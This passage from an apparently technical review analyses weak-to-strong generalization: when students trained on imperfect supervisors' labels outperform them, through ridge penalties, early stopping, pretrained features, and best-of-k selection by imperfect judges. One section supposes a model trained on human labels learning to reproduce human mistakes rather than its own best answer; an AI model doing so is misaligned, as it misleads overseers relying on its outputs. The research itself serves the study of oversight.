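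The best weights in this example depend on only one number that can't be estimated from unlabelled data, the average product of the target and u, which is ½ for one target and −½ for the other. Multiplying each correct label by u and averaging gives an estimate of this number. If the labels contain no noise, choosing the weights from n of them gives an expected student error of 2 + 1/n. Five labels are therefore enough to do better than equal weights, and 100 reduce the expected excess over 2 to 0.01. Someone who knew the target was one of these two functions would need only one label, because the two disagree on every input.

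The same reasoning applies to any number of supervisors. A student trained on a weighted mixture of supervisors' labels is the same mixture of the students trained on each supervisor alone. Choosing among m supervisors therefore requires estimating at most m − 1 unknown averages, one for each independent difference between their students. The number of correct labels needed grows with the number of supervisors, not the number of the student's features. Whether to train on a supervisor's labels or use the supervisor directly depends instead on the average product of the target and the part of the supervisor's output that the student fails to reproduce (v or −v in the example).

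An alternative is to train the student directly on the correct labels alone. Suppose the student has 100 features and can express the target, label noise has variance 1, and the best mixture of three supervisors would give a student error of 0.1. For Gaussian data, Li and Cai's formula gives an error of 0.1 + 2.2/(n − 3) when n correct labels determine the mixture weights. At n = 200 this is 0.11, while least squares on the correct labels alone has an error of about 1. Direct training becomes better only after about 1,080 labels, because its error keeps falling while the mixture's cannot go below 0.1. With a ridge penalty, direct training would need fewer labels to become better.

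These calculations assume squared error, a linear student and correct labels for randomly drawn inputs. Li and Cai tested them only on synthetic data. Random sampling is a weakness when supervisors differ mainly on rare inputs. If one input in a thousand is of this kind, a sample of 100 correctly labeled inputs has a 90% chance of including none of them.

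## Ridge penalties and how fast the student's error falls with data

Even a student that can represent all of its supervisor's errors can reduce them by copying the supervisor only partly. Suppose the target's weight vector has squared length 1, and the supervisor's estimate is the target plus random noise, also of squared length 1, so the supervisor's error is 1. A student that halves this estimate misses half of the target, which adds 0.25 to its error, and keeps half of the noise, which adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.5. If the supervisor had already halved its estimate, halving it again would raise the error from 0.5 to 0.625, and any smaller reduction would also raise it.

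### Correcting a supervisor's weak penalty

Moniri and Hassani prove that the same is true of ridge regression. Their supervisor and student are linear models of the same size, and the inputs vary equally in every direction. The supervisor trains on α examples per dimension, with label noise of variance σ², and the student trains on the supervisor's outputs for new inputs. For a penalty added to the average squared error per example, the best value that Krogh and Hertz found becomes σ²/α for the supervisor. A student with a ridge penalty can beat the supervisor only if the supervisor's penalty is below this value. Otherwise the supervisor has already shrunk its weights enough or too much, and the student's ridge penalty can only shrink them further.

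For example, an unpenalized supervisor with α = 4 and σ² = 1 has an error of 1/3. A student with unlimited inputs and a penalty λ learns the supervisor's weights multiplied by 1/(1 + λ). Its error is lower than the supervisor's for any λ between 0 and 1, and is lowest, at 0.25, when λ = 1/3. A student with only four examples per dimension can reach an error of 0.26.

Outperforming the supervisor is harder for a student with fewer examples than dimensions, because its inputs don't cover every direction and it can't learn the part of the target that lies in the missing ones. With five examples for every six dimensions, the formulas of Moniri and Hassani imply that the student of an unpenalized supervisor can have lower error than the supervisor only if the supervisor's error exceeds 0.54. When the supervisor's error is 0.60, student penalties between about 0.05 and 0.9 achieve this, but the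 best lowers the error only to 0.57.

### Scaling laws without a penalty

These gains apply at a fixed amount of data. In many models, the error falls in proportion to n^(−g) as the number of examples, n, grows. This relation is called a scaling law, and g is its power. At g = 1/2, 100 times as much data reduces the error 10-fold. A student whose error is always half its supervisor's has the same power, and at g = 1/2 the supervisor would need four times as much data to match it at any n. If the student has a higher power, this multiple grows with n.

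Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2024), in *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation*, studied linear students that have more features than examples and no ridge penalty. The weights of such a student are the smallest that fit every label. Ildiz and colleagues found that this student can perform better when trained on a supervisor's labels than on the correct ones.

This is possible because the student learns strong directions, along which the inputs vary a lot, much better than weak ones. The part of the target it fails to learn in the weak directions acts like label noise and distorts its weights everywhere else. A supervisor that leaves the weakest directions out of its labels removes this distortion, and the student loses little because it would have learned little about them anyway. The best supervisor also exaggerates the strong directions, because the student tends to underestimate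 them. If all directions are equally strong, or if there are more examples than features, no supervisor's labels are better than the correct ones.

In one of the paper's examples, the input variance along the i-th direction is 1/i², and the target's squared component there is 1/i^1.5. By the formulas, a student trained by the best possible supervisor has 38% lower error than one trained on correct labels. With a supervisor that omits every direction after about the n-th, the reduction is 36%. Because the cutoff moves in proportion to n, these percentages stay the same as data grow, and the error falls in proportion to 1/√n in all three cases. Ildiz and colleagues prove more generally that when the variances and squared components both fall off as power laws, even the best supervisor cannot change the exponent at which the error falls.

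A student can beat the same model trained on correct labels without beating its supervisor. In this example, the supervisor that omits the weak directions has an error 25% lower than its student's. Still, the result shows that training on correct labels, which PGR uses as its ceiling, does not always set an upper limit on the student's accuracy. In a test on small photographs, Ildiz and colleagues used simple convolutional networks to supervise a larger pretrained one. The student always beat its supervisor but never beat the same network trained on correct labels, which they explain by saying that the supervisors did not omit the right features.

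### Penalties that change the power

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* that the error of a student with a ridge penalty can fall as a higher power of the amount of data than its supervisor's error does. Both models are random-feature networks. The supervisor fits n noisy labels of the target, and the student fits the supervisor's outputs on fresh inputs.

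The result depends on how many components of the target each model learns. Let the k-th component have strength k^(−s) in the random features, and let the target's squared size there be k^(−(1+q)). A model learns roughly the first K components. K cannot exceed the number of examples or the number of random features, and a ridge penalty λ limits it to about (n/λ)^(1/s). If one ignores constant factors and the network is wide enough, the supervisor's error has two parts:

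- noise of about 1/n in each component it learns, or K/n in total;
- the part of the target beyond the K-th component, about K^(−q).

A larger K increases the noise and reduces the missing part. The two are equal at K = n^(1/(1+q)), where the error falls as n^(-q/(1+q)). For q up to 2s, no method of learning from n noisy labels can guarantee a faster rate.

When s = 2 and q = 2, the best power is 2/3. Suppose both models have n random features. A supervisor with a penalty of 1/n learns about n components, so it keeps noise of order 1 and its error never falls, however many labels it gets. The student trains on n inputs labelled by this supervisor. Its penalty is n^(1/3), so it learns only n^(1/3) components. With 1,000 labels it learns about 10 components, keeps noise of about 10/1,000 = 0.01 and misses about 1/10² = 0.01 of the target. With a million labels it learns about 100 components,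 and both parts of the error fall to 0.0001. The student's error thus falls with the best possible power. The supervisor's labels contain the information the student needs, and the student avoids most of their noise by not learning the components that carry it.

The table gives the powers for this supervisor and three others. In the last row, q = 4.

| Supervisor | Supervisor's power | Best student's power |
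|---|---|---|
| Penalty tuned optimally | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Penalty too weak, so noise dominates | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Penalty so weak that the error never falls | 0 | 2/3 |
| Too few random features (n^0.4) | 0.65 | 0.80 |

A student's error can never fall with data at a faster power-law rate than that of an optimally tuned supervisor. If noise dominates the supervisor's error, some choice of ridge penalty and width always gives the student a faster rate than the supervisor.

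The last row shows that a higher power is sometimes possible when noise does not dominate. A network with few random features mixes up components, which causes errors even if its training labels are perfect. These errors are largest in the weakest components that the supervisor learns. In this example the supervisor learns n^0.25 components and the student learns n^0.2, so the student leaves out the components with the largest errors. The student gains only if it has more random features than its supervisor and the target is concentrated in the strong components (q > s).

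In every case where the power improves, the student learns fewer components than its supervisor. If the student has unlimited inputs, its penalty no longer matters and only its width limits what it learns. It can then improve the power only if it is narrower than its supervisor, which makes the nominally strong student the smaller network.

These results are consistent with those of Ildiz and colleagues, because Wu and colleagues compare the student with its supervisor, while Ildiz and colleagues compare it with a student trained on correct labels. The ridge student's best power is also no higher than the best power from training on the original labels. In the early-stopped networks that Oliveira and Paquette analyse, the student's error can fall to the square of the supervisor's, but their supervisor learns from unlimited noiseless data, so only its width limits it.

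Wu and colleagues prove that their deterministic equivalent approximates the error of real networks through both stages of training, which Oliveira and Paquette had to assume. But the proof has a fixed margin of error, which can be larger than the student's error when that error is very small. For many combinations of s and q, they therefore prove the powers only for the deterministic equivalent. In simulations with 20,000 components, the student's error closely followed the predicted curves.

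### Limited data in place of a penalty

In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) found that, with the right number of labels, a student can outperform its supervisor even if the two have the same capacity and the student trains without a penalty until it fits every label.

Both models are linear with p weights and choose the smallest weights that fit their labels. As in a noiseless chain of least-squares students, the student copies the supervisor exactly if it has at least p labels. With fewer, it loses the part of the supervisor's weights that lies in directions its inputs don't cover. If the inputs varied equally in all directions, this loss would shrink the target and the noise by the same proportion, and the student would beat the supervisor only if the supervisor did worse than a model that always answers 0. When the inputs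 vary more in some directions than others, the student keeps more of the weights in those directions, so having too few labels acts much like a ridge penalty.

In the simulations, the supervisor learned 400 weights from 200 noisy labels, and the input variance along the i-th direction fell as i^(−1.8). With label noise of variance 0.5, the student became better than its supervisor at about 17 labels. Its advantage shrank towards zero as the number of labels approached 400, where it would have copied the supervisor exactly. With a steeper fall, i^(−2.2), the student needed about 38 labels to become better. When the noise variance was 2 in this steeper case, the student was better than the supervisor with one or two labels, worse with 3 to 29, and better again with more.

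In a second model, the student has more capacity than the supervisor. The supervisor has unlimited noiseless data but few random features, and the student has more features. How much of the supervisor's error the student filters out depends on its number of labels or its number of features, whichever is smaller. In one example, the inputs have 400 dimensions, of which 20 matter for the target, the supervisor has 16 features and the student has 320. The formulas predict that the student beats the supervisor with about 45 to 143 labels, does worse with about 143 to 649, and beats it again with any larger number. The student does worse in the middle range because of the least-squares peak, which lies at 320 labels, the number of the student's features. Beyond 649 labels, the number of features determines how much error the student filters out, and further labels only make its fit more precise.

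In the equal-capacity model, therefore, collecting more of the supervisor's labels eventually eliminates the student's advantage. Zeinalpour and Najafi note that Busbridge and colleagues (2025) observed a similar decline in language models. But Zeinalpour and Najafi's equal-capacity supervisor had no penalty either, despite its noisy labels, so the student's shortage of data makes up for the supervisor's missing penalty, as the ridge penalty does in Moniri and Hassani's model.

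### Marks of a strong model

Early stopping also filters out noise, because the student copies the supervisor least in the weak directions. In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate how much this helps when linear models are trained on each example once and the target lies entirely within a few leading directions.

Suppose the strength of the kth direction falls as k^(−2) in both models. A supervisor trained on n labels learns roughly √n directions, each with noise of about 1/n, so its error falls as n^(−1/2). With the best stopping time, the student's error falls as n^(−0.9), apart from logarithmic factors, and its PGR approaches 100% as n grows. Learning only the few directions that matter would give n^(−1), but early stopping does not separate them sharply from the rest, so the student has to learn roughly n^0.1 directions to learn the important ones well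 enough.

According to the paper, a strong model has features that span many directions, strengths that fall off slowly, and a task that occupies few of the leading directions. Only the last property comes from the analysis of weak supervision; the other two come from the opposite case, in which a strong model teaches a weaker one. Under weak supervision, slowly falling strengths actually make the filtering less effective. With the same supervisor, a student's power is 0.84 if its strengths fall as k^(−1.1) and 0.93 if they fall as k^(−3). In tests with pretrained image models, the more accurate ones needed fewer dimensions to keep 90% of their performance, which fits the idea that good pretraining concentrates a task in a few directions.

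### The effect of a badly tuned supervisor

In each of these models except that of Ildiz and colleagues, the student outperforms the supervisor because something prevents it from copying the supervisor completely, and because the supervisor had learned too much noise or had too few features.

| Model | What restrains the student | What was wrong with the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Moniri and Hassani | Ridge penalty | Penalty too weak |
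| Wu, Chen and colleagues | Ridge penalty, data or width | Too many noisy components, or too few random features |
| Zeinalpour and Najafi, equal capacity | Few labels | No penalty, despite noisy labels |
| Zeinalpour and Najafi, wider student | Few labels or limited width | Too few random features |
| Wu, Zhang and colleagues | Stopping time | Learned directions the task did not need |

If the supervisor's fault is poor tuning, tuning it better would have removed the student's advantage. The student has no more information about the target than the supervisor's original labels contained, so it cannot beat the best method of learning from those labels. In Moniri and Hassani's model, the target's weights are random Gaussian numbers, so the best method is ridge regression with the penalty σ²/α. A student can do better only with information from elsewhere, such as a direction it learned in pretraining.

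The choice of baseline can change the sign of the PGR. In the example with four examples per dimension, the best student lowers the error from 0.333 to 0.25, which is a PGR of 25% if the ceiling error is zero. With its own best penalty, the supervisor would have had an error of 0.236, and the same student's PGR would be −6%. A reported gain over a supervisor with an untuned penalty or training time may therefore come from the supervisor's poor tuning.

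If the supervisor is a person, or a model that nobody can retrain, restraining the student may be the only remedy. The right amount of restraint depends on how noisy the supervisor is, which may be impossible to tell from its labels alone. In the example that opened this section, the supervisor's estimate has a squared length of 2. If the target also had a squared length of 2, a perfect supervisor would give an estimate of that same length, and halving it would raise the error from 0 to 0.5.

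## Students that already hold useful features from pretraining

A student can surpass even a well-tuned supervisor if it already has information about the target from pretraining, when language models learn to predict large amounts of text. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for cases where weak labels draw out this knowledge instead of teaching it. Burns and colleagues hoped their weak labels would do this.

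A student needs far less information to choose between rules it already has than to learn a new one. Suppose pretraining has given the student the target's exact weight vector but not its sign, so it must choose between two opposite classifiers. The supervisor's direction is fixed at 36° from the target's, and it mislabels 20% of inputs. The correct classifier agrees with 80% of the supervisor's labels and the opposite one with 20%. If the student picks whichever agrees with most of eleven labels, it gets the correct classifier, and zero error, about 99% of the time. A Hebb student without this knowledge would end with the supervisor's 20% error, however many labels it had.

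### A starting point near the target

Moniri and Hassani give a linear version of this idea. Pretraining supplies the student with one direction, and the student's ridge penalty shrinks its weights in every direction except that one. The earlier supervisor, with four examples per dimension, noise variance 1 and the best possible penalty, has an error of 0.236, and no student with an ordinary ridge penalty can improve on it. For a student with unlimited inputs and the best penalty of this new kind, their formula gives an error of 0.202 if the pretrained direction has an overlap of 0.8 with the target, and 0.124 if the overlap is 0.95. The supervisor's noise is spread over many directions, with very little along the pretrained one, so the student can copy the supervisor fully in that direction and shrink the rest, which is noisier, more strongly. Even at an overlap of 1, an error of 0.056 remains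 because the supervisor's penalty has shrunk the target by 24% and the student cannot undo this.

With a nonlinear target, the starting point can determine whether the student learns anything. Suppose the target is a function of z, the input's component along one direction. If the function is correlated with z, gradient descent finds the direction quickly. A function such as z³ − 3z, which is correlated with neither z nor z², is much harder to learn. The lowest power of z correlated with a function is its information exponent, p, which is 3 in this example. Early in training, the pull towards the target's direction is proportional to R^(p−1), where R is the student's overlap with that direction. A random start in N dimensions has an overlap of only about 1/√N, so for p = 3 the pull is of order 1/N and the noise in the updates overwhelms it.

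*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. When p is at least 3 and the number of examples grows in proportion to N, a randomly initialized student learns nothing in the limit, even from correct labels. The "ceiling" in the PGR would then lie below the supervisor. The paper's pretrained student starts from the direction in which unlabelled inputs vary most and uses the weak labels to choose its sign. If this direction is close enough to the target's, training keeps the student in a region around the target.

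For the three activation functions examined, the proof guarantees a region of only 0.6° to 6.1° around the target, although the region extended to about 50° in simulations. The error bound also contains a term that grows with the supervisor's bias. If the supervisor lies within the region too, the bound is at least the supervisor's own squared distance from the target, so the bound proves a gain only over supervisors outside the region. The simulations provide better evidence of a gain, as well-initialized students quickly outperformed their supervisor, then slowly drifted back towards its level.

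### An easy direction from the labels, a hard one from pretraining

In Moniri and Hassani's nonlinear model, the target is the sum of two functions, each depending on one direction in input space. The first function has an information exponent of 1, which makes its direction easy to learn, and the second has a higher exponent. Moniri and Hassani compare this to holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language. Vocabulary and grammar are fairly easy to learn but specific to the language, whereas logical reasoning is hard to learn but useful for many other tasks.

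The supervisor is a two-layer network with random initial weights. One gradient step on its first layer moves each neuron's weights roughly along the average of label times input. The easy function is correlated with its component of the input, so this average points partly along the easy direction. The hard function has no such correlation and contributes nothing to the average, so the step aligns the supervisor's weights with the easy direction but not with the hard one.

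The student's first layer starts with a component along the hard direction, which represents what the student learned from other tasks in pretraining. The student then takes one gradient step on the supervisor's labels. The step adds a component along the easy direction and is too small to remove the one along the hard direction, so the student ends up aligned with both. Its alignment with the hard direction comes only from its initialization, because the labels contain no more information about that direction than the labels in Hara and Hino's model do about the hidden factor.

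The theorem covers only the first layer. It does not give the student's error or prove that the output weights combine the two directions correctly.

### How further training erases the hard direction

Moniri and Hassani note that too much training on the supervisor's labels can make the student forget the hard direction. For example, suppose the target is the sum of an easy part and a hard part, each with variance 1, and the supervisor's labels contain only the easy part. A student that starts with only the hard part learns the easy part as it trains on these labels. But any response to the hard part increases the squared error against the labels, so training removes that response.

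If the student learns the easy part as fast as it loses the hard part, its error falls from 1 to 0.5 when both changes are half complete, then rises back to 1, the supervisor's error. If it learns the easy part ten times as fast, its error falls to 0.05 before rising. In both cases imitation error decreases throughout, so agreement with the supervisor can't be used to decide when to stop. Early stopping here preserves what the student had before training, whereas in random-feature networks it keeps out the supervisor's errors.

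A student can also forget something it learned during weak supervision. This can happen in the model of Oh and colleagues, where a student without pretraining learns hard signals from inputs that also contain easy ones. Each input also includes a patch of random noise, and the outcome depends on whether the student fits its labels mainly by using the signals or by memorizing the noise.

When data are scarce, memorization dominates, and the student fits wrong labels through the noise patches. This overfitting is benign if the student also learns the hard signals well enough, which depends on the ratio

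n p_b² ‖ν‖⁴ / (σ⁴N),

where n is the number of labels, p_b the share of inputs with both kinds of signal, ‖ν‖ the strength of the hard signals and σ² the noise variance per dimension. Above a constant, the student's error on inputs with hard signals alone falls exponentially as the ratio rises. Below a similar constant, the student keeps a substantial share of the supervisor's error.

In the simulations, 40% of inputs had only easy signals, 30% had only hard ones and 30% had both, and the supervisor was 85% accurate. The student fitted every label both with 75 labels, where the ratio is about 0.5, and with 2,000, where it is about 14. Its accuracy remained close to the supervisor's with 75 labels but exceeded it with 2,000.

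With 20,000 labels, the student learned the signals faster than it could memorize noise, so its accuracy peaked early and then declined. Correctly labelled inputs with a hard signal outnumber wrongly labelled ones by three to one, so they have more influence at first. Once the student fits the correct labels, they hardly affect its weights, and the wrong labels cause most of the remaining updates. Perceptron learning fails for a similar reason when an accurate student updates only on inputs where it disagrees with its supervisor. Oh and colleagues prove the early success but offer only an intuitive explanation for the later decline.

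They also tried handwritten digits, some of which they darkened to make them hard to recognize. The student was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than its supervisor with 500 labels, 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000 and 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. This rise and fall fits the theory, but the evidence is weak because the student's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1 to 4 points across runs.

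### Finding a direction within a known subspace

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) proves, under fairly strict conditions, that a student can train for many steps without losing its pretrained features. The target is a reward that sums contributions from several tasks, each depending on one direction in the input space. The student has one group of neurons per task. For the task that the supervisor teaches, pretraining has given the student a subspace that contains the right direction, but not the direction itself. This subspace has s dimensions, far fewer than the N dimensions of the input. The supervisor is a small network that has learned this task well and none of the others.

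The student generates inputs that lie almost entirely within the subspace, and the supervisor gives each a score r. The student trains on r·e^r, after scaling down and clipping large scores. This helps because the expansion of r·e^r includes an r² term. The square of the task's function is correlated with z², although the function itself is not, so for p = 4 the pull towards the right direction is proportional to R instead of R³. A random start within the subspace also has an overlap of about 1/√s instead of 1/√N.

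By the main theorem, a constant share of the task's neurons is closely aligned with the right direction after about s^(3/2) examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. This number does not depend on the number of input dimensions. In the paper's simulation, N = 1,024 and s = 128, so s^(3/2) is about 1,400. The corresponding estimate for ordinary training on correct labels, with inputs from the whole space, is N²s, or about 130 million, even if the neurons start inside the subspace.

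After 10,000 steps of weak supervision, the first task's neurons that had started with enough overlap reached an overlap of about 0.95, and the second task's neurons kept their own direction. In the ordinary training run, the first task's neurons had not converged after 20 million steps, and the second task's neurons had left their own direction and reached an overlap of about 0.8 with the first task's. The two directions have an overlap of 0.3, so the second task's neurons started closer to the first task's direction than most of its own neurons, whose initial overlap was typically around 0.09. Because the pull toward that direction is proportional to R³, the second task's neurons moved toward it much faster.

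Awano and Suzuki present this as an advantage of weak supervision over fine-tuning on correct labels, but the two runs also used different inputs and transformed the labels differently. Correct labels for the inputs the student generates would meet the theorem's conditions with zero supervisor error, so the guarantee would be at least as good. The remaining advantage is practical, because a supervisor can label any input the student generates, while correct labels usually come as a fixed dataset.

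Several conditions must hold. The supervisor's error and the share of inputs outside the subspace must both be small compared with 1/√s. Every other task must occupy more neurons than the taught task, count for less in the reward, or both. The taught task's function must be even, with the same value at z and −z. If it isn't even, the transformed labels can be correlated with z itself. This correlation pushes neurons of every task towards the taught direction wherever they start, so the student forgets the other tasks.

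The guarantee for the taught task is also no better than the supervisor's own error. The student surpasses its supervisor only in that it keeps features for the other tasks. Keeping them may not improve its outputs, because the theorem covers only the first layer. If the student then fitted its output weights to the supervisor's labels, the weights on the other tasks' neurons would go to zero, since the labels carry no information about those tasks. Awano and Suzuki suggest penalising changes to the output weights from their starting values, but have not analysed this.

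### Labels close to random guessing

*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) shows that a student with good enough features can learn from labels that look almost random. As the problem grows, the supervisor's accuracy approaches 50%, while the student's approaches either 100% or 50%, even though the student could copy the supervisor exactly.

The supervisor and the student are both linear classifiers with the smallest weights that fit all their training labels. The supervisor learns from n correct labels, and the student learns from a larger number of labels produced by the supervisor. Each model has a small group of strong features, which includes the target's direction, and a very large group of weak ones. The student's features emphasize the strong group more than the supervisor's do.

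The student's accuracy depends on the ratio of two quantities. Survival is the size of the target's component in the student's output, and contamination is the size of everything else in it. For Gaussian inputs,

student accuracy = ½ + arctan(survival/contamination)/π,

which is the perceptron formula in another form, since the ratio is the cotangent of the angle between student and target. A supervisor that is right 51% of the time has a ratio of 0.031. If training on the student's features makes the ratio ten times larger, the student is 60% accurate. If it makes the ratio a thousand times larger, the student is 99% accurate. In the theorem, the ratio goes either to infinity or to zero as n grows, which is why the student ends up nearly perfect or no better than chance.

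The outcome depends on both the features and the number of labels. In one setting that Wu and Sahai chart, the supervisor has n^1.4 features, n^0.4 of them strong, and the student has n^2.5, n^0.8 of them strong. Their formula predicts that the student fails with fewer than n^1.2 labels and succeeds with between n^1.2 and n^1.7. For n = 1,000, ignoring constant factors, the student would succeed with about 4,000 to 126,000 labels, and the theorem does not cover larger numbers. If the student had only n² features, it would fail throughout that range. The extra weak features help because they spread the contamination more thinly.

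A student with the same features as its supervisor fails whenever the supervisor does, so more labels cannot replace better features. The sharp transition is also an idealization that requires the target to lie along one of the main directions in which the features vary, which Wu and Sahai consider rare in practice. Accuracy changed gradually in simulations with n = 50.

They also expect, but don't prove, that the student can learn to imitate its supervisor. This could happen if most of the supervisor's weight lies along a wrong direction that is moderately strong in the student's features, because with enough labels the student would learn that direction too.

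### Whether a real student has the features

Except in the model of Oh and colleagues, the student has its useful features by assumption before training begins. The theorems therefore show what weak labels can do once the student has those features, but not whether a particular language model has them for a particular task.

Yao and colleagues tested this on 154 pretraining checkpoints from a 6.9-billion-parameter language model and 317 from a 7-billion-parameter one. They froze the network at each checkpoint and trained a linear classifier on it to judge which responses were helpful or harmless, using labels from a model with about 1 billion parameters. With roughly the first 15 checkpoints of the smaller model, the student failed to beat its supervisor. Later checkpoints did better until the improvement levelled off.

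Student accuracy closely followed the accuracy of linear probes (linear classifiers trained on a network's internal activations), with an R² of about 0.90 in one case. But the student is itself a linear classifier on frozen activations, so the probe's accuracy is close to the best the student could achieve. The result supports the claim that elicitation needs good features, though it does not provide a way to check for them on tasks without correct labels.

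### When the student can also predict human errors

Pretraining on human text may teach the student both the target and which mistakes people make, and weak labels could elicit either kind of knowledge. Burns and colleagues warn that a model trained on human labels may learn to predict what a human would say instead of giving its own best answer.

Suppose a student uses Bayes' theorem to choose between a rule that gives the correct answer and one that gives the answer a human would give. Humans are wrong on 10% of inputs, and the second rule predicts their answers perfectly, including the mistakes. Even if the student initially favours the correct rule by a million to one, about 43 human labels are typically enough to make the two rules equally likely. If the second rule predicts only 95% of human answers, it takes about 110 labels. If it predicts fewer than 90%, the correct rule fits the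 labels better, and more labels strengthen the student's preference for it. In this example, elicitation with plentiful data gives correct answers only if the student predicts human answers less accurately than humans perform the task.

Language models can already predict some human errors. *HACHIMI-II* (2026), a study of simulated students, finds that models asked to play a student draw on knowledge the student lacks. It counters this with an explicit model of the learner's behaviour. A learner might, for example, average the speeds of a trip made at 30 km/h one way and 60 km/h back, and answer 45 km/h instead of 40. Predicting this requires knowing both the right method and how the learner departs from that method, so better knowledge of the subject can also improve predictions of mistakes.

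Prompted models still do this imperfectly. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026), models playing young learners erred mostly by being too competent. More capable models generally made this mistake less often, but more reasoning effort did not consistently help. These models had only instructions to imitate a learner. A student trained on human labels gets direct feedback whenever it fails to reproduce a human mistake, so it could become better at predicting such mistakes.

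Experiments with small models as supervisors may understate this problem, because pretraining text probably contains many more examples of human mistakes than of a particular small model's mistakes. Collecting labels only where humans are reliable removes the evidence for the human-answer rule but adds none against it, since that rule and the correct rule give the same answers there. Only correct labels for inputs that humans usually get wrong can provide evidence for the correct rule, and these are the hardest labels to obtain.

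## Selecting and training outputs with an imperfect reward model

An imperfect supervisor can also score a model's answers instead of labelling inputs. Developers use the scores to select among finished answers or to train the model to produce higher-scoring ones. The supervisor then doesn't have to produce good answers itself, but both methods favour answers it overrates.

### A judge that selects among k answers

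Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, solve a model of output selection. The proposer, which generates the answers, is a Bayesian linear regression fitted to noisy labels of a linear target. Bayesian regression gives a distribution over weights instead of a single estimate, so the proposer's answers to an input follow a Gaussian distribution. The prior pulls the weights towards zero, which biases the mean of this distribution away from the target's answer. The variance comes from the label noise and the remaining uncertainty about the weights.

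The procedure draws k answers independently. A judge, a linear model with its own weight vector, scores each answer y as −(y − judge's answer)². The procedure then outputs one answer with probability proportional to e^(score/T), where T is the temperature. When T is very high, all k answers are about equally likely, while at T = 0 the procedure always picks the highest-scoring answer, which is best-of-k selection.

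With k = 1 the judge has no influence. The answer's distance from the target is the bias plus a random deviation with mean 0, so

error of one answer = bias² + variance.

With unlimited answers at T = 0, some answer lies arbitrarily close to the judge's own, because a Gaussian distribution covers every number. The procedure selects that answer, so

error with unlimited answers = (judge's answer − target's answer)²,

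however good or bad the proposer is. Unlimited selection therefore copies the judge completely, as unrestrained training copies a supervisor that the student can represent.

Suppose the proposer is unbiased with variance 1. Unlimited selection lowers the error from 1 to 0.25 if the judge's answer is 0.5 away from the target's, but raises it to 4 if the judge's answer is 2 away. The table gives the errors for best-of-k selection with finite k.

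| Judge's distance from the target | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 | Unlimited k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.99 | 2.46 | 3.90 | 4 |

Choosing between two answers helps with every judge in the table. If c is the judge's distance from the target, the error at k = 2 is 1 − (2/π)e^(−c²), which is always below 1. With so few answers, even the one nearest to the judge's is usually a typical answer for the proposer. A larger sample also contains rare answers close to the judge's wrong one, and selection then finds them. For large k, the general formula of Halder and Pehlevan becomes

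error ≈ c² + (½ − c²)/(f²k²),

where f is the density of the proposer's answers at the judge's answer. If c exceeds 0.71, the second term is negative and the error approaches its limit from below, so some finite k must be better than unlimited sampling.

Averaging the ten answers in this example would give an error of 0.1 without a judge, and selection gives a lower error only if the judge is fairly accurate. Selection is more useful when the proposer is biased, since averaging does not remove the bias, or when the answers are texts, which cannot be averaged.

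### The 1/k² law

When the judge agrees with the target, the error falls as 1/k². If f is the probability density of answers at the target, each answer lands within a small distance r of the target with probability about 2fr, and all k answers fall outside this range with probability about e^(−2fkr). The distance to the nearest answer then has an exponential distribution with mean 1/(2fk), so the mean squared error is 1/(2f²k²). For an unbiased proposer with variance s², this error is πs²/k². Bias multiplies the error by e^(bias²/s²), which is about 55 for a bias of two standard deviations, because fewer answers fall near the target.

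Doubling k divides this error by four, while doubling the training data may hardly change it, because the proposer's answers reproduce the label noise however accurately it estimates the target. Halder and Pehlevan conclude that extra sampling helps more than extra training data when the judge is good and the task is easy.

The law depends on how the proposer's answers are distributed near the target. If their density shrinks to zero in proportion to the distance from the target raised to the power β, the error falls only as k^(−2/(1+β)). At β = 1, doubling k halves the error.

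### The best temperature and the best judge

Raising the temperature is another way to limit a poor judge's influence. As k grows, the procedure approaches sampling from the proposer's distribution reweighted by e^(score/T). For a proposer with variance 1, the reweighted distribution is again Gaussian. Its mean has moved a share q = 1/(1 + T/2) of the way from the proposer's mean to the judge's answer, and its variance has shrunk to 1 − q. If the proposer is unbiased, the error is

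q²c² + (1 − q).

The first term is the part of the judge's error that the output copies, and the second is the randomness that remains after selection. If c is below 0.71, copying the judge fully (T = 0) is best. Otherwise the best share is q = 1/(2c²), which gives an error of 1 − 1/(4c²). For a judge at distance 1, the best T is 2 and the error is 0.75. For a judge at distance 2, the best T is 14 and the error is 0.94, compared with 4 at T = 0.

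When the judge is at distance 1, a single answer and the judge's own answer both have an error of 1, so the selected answer is more accurate than either. As with a ridge penalty, the gain comes from copying the supervisor only partly. Choosing the right temperature requires knowing c, which cannot be determined from the judge's scores.

The judge that gives the lowest error can differ from the target. If the proposer is biased and T is above 0, the selected answers lie on average between the proposer's mean and the judge's answer, so the judge must overshoot the target for their average to equal it. Suppose the target's answer is 1, the proposer's mean is 0.8 and T is twice the proposer's variance. With unlimited answers to select from, the selected answers average halfway between 0.8 and the judge's answer, so the best judge's answer is 1.2. The overshoot disappears at T = 0, where only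 the judge's answer matters.

### Tests on school mathematics

Halder and Pehlevan tested the predictions on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Six open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters generated the answers, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. One judge, the general-purpose model Mistral-7B-Instruct, scored each answer from 0 to 10 after either a short or a detailed prompt. The other, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, is a reward model that checks every step of a solution. They measured error as the share of selected answers that were wrong.

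With Mistral as judge, the error was lowest at a finite k and at an intermediate temperature. The detailed prompt, which made the judge stronger, lowered the best temperature but hardly changed the best k. With the step-checking judge at T = 0, the error fell almost steadily as k grew. This judge raised Llama's accuracy from 77% to 87%, while Mistral raised it by only 1 percentage point.

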